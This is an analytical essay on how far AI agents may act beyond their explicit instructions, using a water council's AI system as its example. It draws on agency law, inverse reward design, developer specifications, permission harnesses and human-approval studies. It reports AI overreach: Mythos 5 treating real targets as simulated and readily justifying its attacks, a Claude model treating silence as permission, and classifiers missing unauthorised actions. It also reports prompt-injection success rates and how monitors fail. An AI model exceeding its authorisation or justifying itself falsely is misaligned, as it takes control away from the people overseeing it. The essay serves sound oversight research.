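A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The law then treats the act as if the agent had been authorised from the start. The principal may ratify in words or by conduct that reasonably implies consent. Silence can be enough if the principal knows what happened and would be expected to object, especially if she keeps the benefits.

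Ratification requires knowledge of the material facts. Suppose the system lowers the water pressure by 18% and the council receives a quarterly report that shows only a fall in losses. The members do not ratify the reduction by noting the report, because they do not know that it weakened the flow at the hydrants. If the report also shows the weaker flows and the members leave the pressure low for a year, a court could well conclude that they approved the reduction. They could not accept the saved water and reject the weaker hydrants, because a principal must ratify the whole of a transaction or none of it.

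Like the ultra vires doctrine, ratification mostly settles, after the event, who is bound or must pay, and later approval is still uncertain when the system acts. An operator should therefore record the original act as overreach even if the council later approves it.

If a principal repeatedly learns of small unauthorised acts and never objects, the agent may reasonably conclude that she permits similar acts in future. Suppose the system lowers the pressure by 2% each quarter and reports every change accurately. After ten quarters without an objection, the pressure is about 18% lower (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). The members have tolerated each reduction without ever considering the total.

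### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An AI system is not an agent in law. As the legal scholar Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents*, the Restatement allows only a "person" to be an agent, meaning an individual, an organisation or a government body. The council's legal relationship is with its staff and its supplier, and the rules of agency serve only as a model for how the system should behave. The model also has a limited range. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, observes that work of this kind relies heavily on common law and leaves out civil, religious and customary law.

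Kolt finds the model useful for interpreting instructions. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't say which platform to use, whom to sell to or how to advertise. A human agent would also have to fill in such details by inferring what the principal reasonably wants, and in some circumstances would have a duty to ask.

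What lets the principal be brief is the agent's duty of loyalty. Because the agent must act for the principal's benefit, the Restatement's commentary explains, the principal need not "graft explicit qualifications and prohibitions" onto her instructions. Kolt argues that AI agents need an equivalent duty, but that the usual means of upholding it work badly for them:

- **Disclosure.** Agents must report important facts that they know or should know, but finding out what an AI model knows is an open scientific problem.
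- **Incentives.** A share of the profits motivates a person and means nothing to a system that does not value money. Training it to value money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent.
- **Monitoring.** People cannot keep up with an agent that works at superhuman speed, and a second AI system that watches the first may have the same faults.
- **Enforcement.** Fines and disgrace do not deter software, and switching it off may be expensive if an essential service depends on it.

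Kolt also argues that AI agents often do harm because they lack competence, whereas human agents do it because they lack loyalty. The 2026 incidents fit this distinction less well. When Mythos 5 was wrong about whether its targets were real, it consistently erred in the direction that let it carry on, which looks more like a bad motive than a lack of skill.

A language model can apply the test of reasonable belief, perhaps better than many people. But the test developed among people who risk their jobs, and sometimes their savings, if they apply it too loosely. An engineer who isn't sure that a belief is reasonable has a personal reason to ask before acting. A language model lacks that reason, so a council cannot assume that the test will make it as cautious.

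Kolt also considers loyalty to the principal too narrow an aim, because an agent can serve one person faithfully while harming everyone else. The water system needs to consider fire crews and households, who are not its principals, even if the council forgets to.

### Terms that nobody wrote down

English judges fill gaps in contracts in a similar way. They will read in a term so obvious that, had a bystander suggested it during the negotiations, both sides would have replied "of course". The chair of the water council gave much the same answer to the question about the hospital's pressure. In an 1889 case, the steamship *Moorcock* was damaged when it settled on the riverbed at low tide beside a jetty. The contract did not mention the riverbed, but the judges held that the jetty's owners had implicitly promised to take reasonable care to find out whether it was safe. A comparable term for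 the water system would require it to check the hydrants before lowering the pressure. Judges imply such terms sparingly, and fairness alone is not enough.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI systems should learn to fill gaps as people do with contracts. Contracts are bound to be incomplete, but people manage with them because law and culture supply the missing terms and help to enforce them. A person who exploits a gap may lose a lawsuit, a customer or the goodwill of neighbours. They set out a research programme for reproducing in AI the mental processes people use to connect a short agreement with the law and culture around it.

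The proposal suits councils because implied terms come from the community, so the system does not have to find a single intention behind a vote when there may not be one. It can learn that towns need working hydrants even if the three members disagree about everything else.

In 2018, no AI system had anything like the knowledge needed to fill such gaps. Today's language models have learned from statutes, codes of practice and a vast number of complaints about people who broke unwritten rules. The remaining task is to make them act on this knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that whenever a system's stated reward differs from what people value, the system and those people are in effect opponents, and each can gain at the other's expense. A system scored only on measured losses gains nothing by honouring an implied term that makes its work harder.

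Custom can also be a poor guide. If water companies did lower the pressure to meet their leakage targets in the 1990s, a system that learned only from their conduct would conclude that this was normal. It would also need to learn about the objections to the practice.

### The stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a mathematical version of reading a goal in context. An ordinary AI system maximises its stated goal, but a system using inverse reward design treats the goal as evidence of what its author wants, interpreted in light of the situations the author had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states the central assumption that an author is likely to choose a goal that leads to good behaviour in those situations. This assumption does not imply that the goal will lead to good behaviour in other situations.

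Let g be the stated goal and w a possible true goal. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of w given g is

P(w | g) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × V(g, w)) / Z(w)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(w) is how likely w seemed before the author stated any goal. V(g, w) measures how good, by the standard of w, the results of pursuing g would be in the situations the author considered. β expresses how carefully the author chose, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × V) over every goal the author could have stated.

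Suppose the water system starts with a 50% probability that the council cares about hydrants. The council said "cut losses" when it could have said "cut losses and keep the hydrants strong". If the members pictured only repairs, they would have expected both instructions to lead to the same work, so a council that cares about hydrants was as likely to give the shorter one as a council that doesn't. The probability therefore stays at 50%.

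The result changes if the members had also pictured changes in pressure. For a council that doesn't care about hydrants, let V be 1 for the short version and 0.5 for the long one, because the long one rules out some cheap savings. For a council that does care, let V be 0 for the short version and 0.5 for the long one. If β is 4, the first council chooses the short version 88% of the time and the second chooses it 12% of the time. After hearing the short version, the system should be 88% confident that the council doesn't care. An omission is good evidence of indifference only when the author had considered the matter.

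The system still has to act while it is uncertain. The paper combines inverse reward design with risk-averse planning, in which the system prefers plans with acceptable results under all the likely true goals. If lowering the pressure scores 10 points when hydrants don't matter and −100 when they do, while repairs score 6 either way, a system that guards against the worst case will choose repairs.

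The researchers tested this in Lavaland, a simulated grid whose terrain is either target, dirt, grass or lava. The designer, Alice, wants her robot to reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. She writes its goal using a map without lava, and the researchers then place the robot on a map with lava. Her goal works equally well on the first map however good or bad lava is, so the robot remains unsure about lava and goes round it. In harder versions, the robot had no indicator for lava and had to work from raw observations of the terrain, but it still avoided the lava.

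The same caution applies to unfamiliar things that are good. A robot that avoids lava because it is new would also avoid a new bridge, and a water system built this way might reject a better kind of pipe lining. The method also requires a description of what the author had in mind. A council's minutes and briefing papers might provide one, but operators seldom put these in the prompt. If hydrant pressure isn't represented in the system's data in any form, the system can't account for uncertainty about it.

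Later work has looked for more evidence about the true goal. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate goal for each of several situations, and the system looks for a true goal that would explain them all. A council could similarly state what it wants in a dry summer, in a hard frost and during a large fire, and it would mention the hydrants when describing the fire. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the system asks the designer to choose between candidate goals, and selects the comparisons from which it will learn the most.

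In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues argued that the state in which people have left the world is also evidence of what they want. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking round it. By the same reasoning, a town that has installed, painted and inspected hydrants for decades presumably wants them to work.

Researchers have mostly tested these methods in small simulated worlds, where a program can compare the results of every possible goal. A language model does something similar informally when it considers why a user left something out, but it doesn't calculate probabilities and isn't guaranteed to choose the cautious plan.

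### What developers tell their models

The companies that make the leading models publish documents on how they want the models to interpret instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents have to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. The detailed rules are in the *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI added the rules on autonomy and side effects in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and its summary of the August 2026 revision mentions no change to them.

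Under these rules, an agent and its user must share an understanding of the agent's scope. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (including money spent and data used), and when the agent must stop for approval. It can come from a product's design or from a conversation, and it must always expire. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant first proposes the dates, a hotel area and a budget of $4,000. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time.

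An agent that could do better by going outside its scope has to ask first, and "no exceptions apply", even when the action seems to be in the user's interest. Hacking, deception and acquiring resources need explicit authorisation. Within its scope, the agent should prefer actions that are easy to reverse and disturb other people as little as possible. It should also assume that its actions have real effects unless explicitly told otherwise. This rule is meant to prevent the kind of mistake Mythos 5 made when it treated real systems as simulated.

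Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies more on judgement. Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and respect standards the user has not stated, such as keeping to the programming language already in use. If it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but need not fix them. It should avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but Anthropic lists unnecessary questions during simple tasks as a fault.

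| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is unclear | Make a safe guess or ask, with extra care before costly steps | Find the most plausible reading, and ask if the ambiguity is genuine |
| A useful step lies outside the task | Tell the user and seek approval | Point it out, without necessarily doing it |
| The step could do irreversible harm | Minimise the effects, for example with backups and trial runs | Do not cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked |

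Neither company treats silence as general permission, and neither wants its models to ask about everything. OpenAI's default depends on an agreed boundary, which an operator can check, while Anthropic's depends more on Claude's reading of the situation, which may work better when nobody has thought about the boundary. For the water system, OpenAI's rules would lead the operator to ask whether the agreed scope includes pressure, and Anthropic's would lead Claude to consider what a town expects of its hydrants.

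Few studies directly measure whether models follow these rules. *SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, tested 16 models against their developers' published guidelines and found compliance gaps of up to 20%, but it covers conduct in general rather than agents' scope. AuthorizationBench comes closer, though it was not designed around either document. Models from both companies overreached in its tests. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its text.

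### Inferring limits but not permissions

All these methods require the system to work out what the council would want, which gives it discretion the council never voted for. A system that can infer an unstated limit can infer an unstated permission by the same reasoning. It might conclude that members who care so much about leaks would approve an extra £100,000, or that two old resolutions together justify reduced service. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently did something similar when it treated silence about scope as permission. Agency law carries the same risk, because the rule on incidental acts extends an agent's authority beyond the words that grant it. Kolt notes that reasonable interpretation can sometimes mean departing from explicit instructions.

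One reply is to let the system use its estimate of what the council would accept only to narrow what it may do, not to widen it. A system that trusted its estimate fully would do anything it thought the council would accept. Under this rule, the authorisation must also grant the action, either explicitly or as an ordinary step needed to carry out what it grants. However badly the system misjudges the council, it cannot exceed the authorisation, so its mistakes make it do too little.

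Suppose the council has granted powers to repair pipes and manage pressure:

| Action | In G? | In E? | Result under the one-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a leak | Yes | Yes | Go ahead |
| Lowering the pressure until hydrants run weak | Yes | No | Hold back and report |
| Spending £2.1 million to finish the school repair | No | Yes | Ask |

Both developers' texts contain parts of this rule. OpenAI forbids its models to go outside the scope for the user's own good, and Anthropic tells Claude to be warier of instructions that unlock behaviour than of instructions that make it more careful. Section 3.09 of the Restatement similarly lets an agent infer that her authority has ended.

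However, the rule requires a clear G. If the council grants only a goal, the system must infer which ordinary steps come with it, and that inference does extend authority. Granting powers by kind of action, as suggested earlier, reduces the problem because it leaves only the small steps to inference.

An AI system also exercises power when it infers limits that its council has not set. Suppose the council votes to replace the mains in its poorest district first, and the system decides that members cannot want such an expensive plan. If it quietly left the work undone, it would overrule the vote without exceeding its permissions. A system that infers a limit should therefore tell the council at once, so that members can correct any mistake.

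### An emergency at three in the morning

The one-way rule is hardest to defend when inaction causes the harm. Suppose the council has authorised the system to run one district at 42 metres of pressure at night, down from the normal 50. A warehouse there catches fire at 3 a.m. The fire crew needs more water, and the engineer on duty does not answer the phone.

The system can help without new authority by ending the pressure reduction, since it may reasonably infer that nobody wants reduced pressure during a fire. Returning to 50 metres would raise the flow from the hydrants by about 9%. Suppose a standby pump could raise the pressure to 60 metres and the flow by about 20%. Nobody has authorised the system to use the pump, and the extra pressure might burst an old main and leave the crew with less water than before. Under the one-way rule, the system must leave the pump off even if using it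 would save the building.

Human agents have more freedom. In 1874, English judges made a horse's owner repay a railway company that had paid for a stable without instructions when nobody collected the horse from the station. But in 1921, a railway company lost a case over tomatoes that had begun to rot during a strike. It had sold them without asking the owner, although it could have contacted him. Kolt describes a similar exception in the Restatement, which allows an agent to appoint subagents in an emergency if contacting the principal is not feasible and the action is necessary to protect the principal's interests.

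Copying this exception for an AI system would be risky, because the system would decide for itself when there was an emergency. Suppose real emergencies occur in 1 of every 10,000 situations it assesses, and it recognises all of them. If it also wrongly declares an emergency in 1 of every 1,000 other situations, about 10 of every 11 emergencies it declares will be false. A system biased towards conclusions that help it finish its task would probably declare false emergencies more often.

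The council can instead decide in advance what the system may do in an emergency. Anthropic already does this on a small scale. Whatever the operator's instructions are, Claude should by default direct users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. These actions are narrow and unlikely to do much harm if Claude has misread the situation. The water council could likewise let the system start the standby pump when the fire service's control room requests it, up to a pressure that engineers have tested. The fire crew would get water, and the system would not have to judge whether the fire was serious enough to justify breaking its limits.

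## How permissions, questions and approvals narrow the gap

A council can leave less to inference by granting specific permissions and requiring the system to ask about the rest. Both methods depend on the harness, because it can block a command, while an instruction in a prompt only influences the model.

### What a harness checks

An allowlist names the actions an agent may take, and the harness refuses everything else. Engineers use allowlists to apply the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which to limit an agent. In the water network, the limits might look like this:

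| Level | What the harness limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the system can see | Valve controls, but not the billing system |
| Calls | Whether the current step needs the tool | No valve commands while the system is only reading meters |
| Arguments | The object, amount or recipient | Valves in District 4 only, with no setting below 42 metres |
| Data | How much a tool returns | District totals instead of each household's use |
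| Delegation | What a helper agent receives | The agent that books road closures cannot move valves |

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a set of rules before the call runs. A rule might let an agent send Slack messages only to Alice. If a call matches no rule, the system blocks it and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.

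Writing such rules by hand for every task would take too long, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent messages and posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow both. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts the posts to that name.

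A separate program, which uses logic instead of a language model, compares the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. The change takes effect automatically only if

Allowed(P′) ⊆ Allowed(P)

meaning that the new rules allow no call that the old ones did not. Any other change needs approval. Progent therefore lets a language model's judgement narrow an agent's permissions but not widen them, much like the one-way rule for inferring a council's wishes.

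Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks in which planted text tries to hijack the agent. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, even though the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions to imitate a careless user. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval. Attacks written to mislead the rule-drafting model did only slightly better than ordinary ones.

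These results concern attackers, but the specification gap can arise without one. If the council's goal is to cut losses by 20%, a language model drafting rules from that goal may well include permission to lower the pressure. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task can produce rules that allow too much.

An allowlist also doesn't make an agent choose the smallest permitted step. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test in which six of 11 models chose a tool with more access than necessary in over 30% of cases. Training may help. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks to use only the authority each task needed. Its rate of excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and it completed more tasks safely.

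### How narrow a permission can be

Permissions that fit a task closely remove more unnecessary access, but they also stop more legitimate work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured both effects with 600 task descriptions from an invented company. Each came with the smallest set of the 15 possible permissions that the task needed, and Noyan gave riskier permissions more weight.

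Limiting agents to the permissions of their department removed 27.9% of the weighted access. Adding a small language model that predicted the permissions for each task raised this to 84.4%, but 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 for the predictions instead lowered that share to 11%, but raised the share of tasks that received permissions they did not need from 23% to 42%. Neither model met the standard Noyan had set in advance, that fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a permission they needed. The 84.4% also includes permissions removed by mistake, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

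*PRISM* (2026) instead identifies which permissions matter by removing tools and checking whether an agent can still finish its task. It cut the permissions attached to each role by 78.3%, and the agents succeeded at 78.2% of tasks.

A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. For about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, and 3.2% of the Google tasks, several sets were minimal and each allowed operations the others did not. Similarly, to reduce leakage from a cracked main, the water network's operator could let the system close valves in one street or lower the pressure across the district. Neither permission contains the other, so the principle of least privilege does not determine which to grant. That depends on whether the council would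 rather inconvenience one street or weaken the district's hydrants.

### Steps that pass one at a time

A harness that checks each call separately can miss a harmful sequence. If its rules allow the system to close either of the two mains that supply the hospital, the harness will let the system close both, one after the other.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) adds prohibited combinations to the usual lists of permitted resources, actions and kinds of data. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, the system keeps a history of the session and rejects an action that would complete a prohibited combination. When one agent delegates to another, the second agent gets only the permissions that both have and is bound by every prohibition on either.

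The method is only as precise as its list of action types. In the basic definition, a combination is a pair of different types, so closing two valves does not count, because both actions are of the same type. To include it, the operator would have to define a separate type for each of the hospital's valves, which requires somebody to have noticed the danger already.

Noyan also tested prohibited combinations of permissions, checking for them before each task began. These checks added no measurable protection when the task-by-task predictions were working. Without those predictions, the checks removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted access in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. A task may need two permissions without using them dangerously, so Noyan concludes that the harness has to check combinations while the agent works.

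Gradual changes are easier to control. If a rule lets the system lower the pressure by up to 2 metres at a time, five permitted steps can take it from 50 metres to 40. A rule that the pressure must never fall below 42 metres prevents the fifth step, and can be applied without a record of the first four.

### One supervised day

When the harness cannot settle a question by rule, it can ask a person. Ting Yan compared three ways of doing this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and follow-up tasks. The assistant attempted 11 necessary actions and seven that were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

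One group of 34 approved or denied every action. A second group of 44 decided only on the ten actions that a language model referred to them, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Model referred some actions | Set their own rules |
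|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every attempt by the assistant to read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", as they could not have known this when they set the rule. People in all three groups felt about equally in control.

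After statistical adjustment, the group with its own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference between the rules group and the second group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment doesn't show that setting rules makes people more lenient. The conditions differed in several ways, and people who chose "never" for a category got no prompts in it, so the remaining answers came from more lenient people. Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, although the first 94 people gave a similar result. Participants had nothing real at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes.

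A council that chooses "ask" postpones the decision and passes it to someone who will probably have less time for it. If the members already know they would refuse to publish each household's water use, they should forbid it now.

### Approval fatigue and automatic review

People who face many permission prompts often stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this high rate does not prove that users were careless.

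An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have taken less care than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but that would not readily explain why they caught a smaller share later in a session.

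Auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced in March, replaces many of these prompts with automatic checks. Commands go ahead if they only read or search, or if they match a narrow rule the user has set. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later. Everything else goes to a second language model, the classifier. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged.

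The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. This precaution is sensible because Mythos 5 readily justified its attacks. By default, the classifier's instructions also treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and let a person decide.

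Anthropic measured these error rates:

| | Harmless commands blocked (10,000 real commands) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, it made the same error it was supposed to catch, inferring unstated permission to overwrite the project's history from a user's request for the agent to clean up a proposed code change.

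If these rates held for a water system that sent the classifier 10,000 commands a month, ten of them unauthorised, the classifier would block about 40 harmless commands and miss about two unauthorised ones. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic has a reason to favour automatic review, because it benefits when its agents run longer without interruption. But it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, which surely include changes to a town's water valves.

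Users examine plans more critically than individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of individual requests. Plans may be wrong more often, though a plan also shows users where a series of steps will lead.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied 48 people who supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how people shared the work with the agent and how closely they followed it. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies based on plans, but those strategies helped less with correcting such actions once they were visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a judgement was needed. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said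 they skipped or abandoned an agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it. A plan therefore seems more useful for preventing a bad action than for helping people notice one in progress.

### When a question is worth its cost

The earlier comparison between allowing and asking also gives a simple test for when the water system should ask. If p is again the probability that the council would refuse an action, L the loss if such an action goes ahead, and c the cost of asking, including the delay, the system should ask if

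pL > c

If p is 0.02 and asking costs £20,000, asking is worth the cost when the possible loss is more than £1 million. The system should therefore ask before an action that could lose £5 million, where the expected loss is 0.02 × £5 million = £100,000, but not before one that could lose £100,000, where the expected loss is only £2,000.

As before, the value of a question depends on who answers it. If that person caught only 13.6% of bad actions, as the testers did, a question about the £5 million action would be worth £13,600, less than the cost of asking. Going ahead without asking would still lose £100,000 on average, so the council may do better to forbid the action until someone better informed can answer.

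The rule also requires the system to estimate p for actions that nobody has considered. With a possible loss of £5 million, it should ask whenever p exceeds 0.4%. Nobody has recorded how often councils refuse to weaken hydrants to save water, so the system can hardly tell a 0.3% chance from a 2% chance. If it settles on 0.3%, it will go ahead without asking. A model biased towards finishing its task will tend to choose the lower figure. The size of the possible loss may not influence it much, since Ji and colleagues found that agents acted almost as often when a mistake could do far more damage.

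One way to rely less on the system's estimates is to have it ask whenever an action has certain features that the harness can check. For example, it could ask before any action that it cannot reverse, that it has never taken before, or that affects equipment outside an agreed list. This would produce some needless questions, but the system could not avoid asking by underestimating the risk.

Applying the rule to one action at a time can also hide a large risk. Suppose the system plans the same pressure change in 50 districts, each with a possible loss of £100,000 and a 2% chance that the council would refuse. Each change has an expected loss of £2,000, so none alone justifies a question that costs £20,000. The expected loss from all 50 is £100,000, so the system should ask one question covering them all.

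The number of questions is also a problem. If a council meets once a month and the system has 200 questions for it, a two-hour meeting allows 36 seconds for each, with no time for other business. At £20,000 each, the questions would cost £4 million, twice the project's budget. Each question would also wait about two weeks, on average, for the next meeting. The council could take only the few questions with the highest pL, or group them by kind, since 200 questions about valves may reduce to three about policy. Otherwise, it needs someone else to answer them.

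### What a council can write into its decision

A council can include most of these precautions in its own resolution. The water council might adopt six measures:

| Measure | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Name resources and places | The system may read all flow meters and control valves in Districts 1 to 6, except those on the hospital's mains. |
| Reserve classes of decision | Only the council may lower a district's normal pressure or publish household data. |
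| Require a plan first | Before changing any valve settings in a district, the system must submit a plan showing the expected flow at every hydrant. |
| Appoint a delegate | The chief engineer, or the engineer on duty at night, may answer questions about repairs and temporary valve closures. |
| Set an expiry date | This authorisation ends on 31 March, when all districts return to 50 metres of pressure. |
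| Demand reports | The operator must report any action outside an approved plan within two working days. |

Naming resources has the strongest experimental support, including tests of Progent and of Noyan's permission limits. But those tests used planted attacks and an invented company, so they do not show how much a council would gain. The wording also has no technical force until the operator builds it into the harness, and until then the limit holds only if the model recalls and follows it.

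Some evidence supports reserving decisions, as long as the rule is firm. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules stopped all 31 cases of overreach they covered, while people who had chosen "ask" stopped only 66 of 199. The reserved classes also have to be easy for software to recognise. Yan separately tested a language model that sorted tools into categories from their descriptions. In simulations of "never" rules, it let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. A harness can recognise a change to a district's pressure setting much more reliably than a decision that affects public safety.

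The evidence for requiring a plan comes from Chen and colleagues' small experiment and the rejection rates at Anthropic, neither of which involved a council. A list of valve numbers would mean little to most council members, so the suggested wording asks for the expected flow at each hydrant. The system will also meet situations that the plan does not cover. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a further checkpoint whenever the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope.

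The case for appointing a delegate rests mainly on an analogy with ordinary organisations, whose officers make decisions between meetings. Some software already supports this. Microsoft offers a setting, still in pre-release, that sends an agent's questions to a named person. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the vehicle company Nuro who built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. Neither source measures how good the answers were. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) explains that an overseer needs authority, expertise, a willingness to step in and an accurate picture of the situation. A night engineer who can stop a valve change but cannot see the hydrant flows lacks that picture and would probably approve the change.

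The case for expiry dates also rests on analogy, with laws that lapse unless renewed and with good practice in computer security. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents should periodically stop until a person reviews and reauthorises them. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes permissions that cover a single task and expire when it ends. These proposals would limit how long a forgotten permission can do harm, but neither source tests whether an expiry date reduces overreach while the authorisation lasts. For physical equipment, the resolution also has to specify what happens when the authorisation expires, because if the system's access simply ended, the valves would stay wherever it had last set them.

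The evidence that reports help is weaker than one might expect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a clearer display of what an agent had done. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not noticeably more accurate. Reports also come too late for some harms. The council can restore the pressure after reading a report, but it cannot withdraw household data that burglars have already copied. Shavit and colleagues recommend giving users a ledger of an agent's actions, but say that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

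The harness can produce these reports by comparing its own log of commands with the approved plan and listing every difference. The system should not write them itself, because it will leave out a pressure change if it wrongly believes the change was part of the plan. Shavit and colleagues also warn that an agent asked to explain itself afterwards is likely to invent its reasons.
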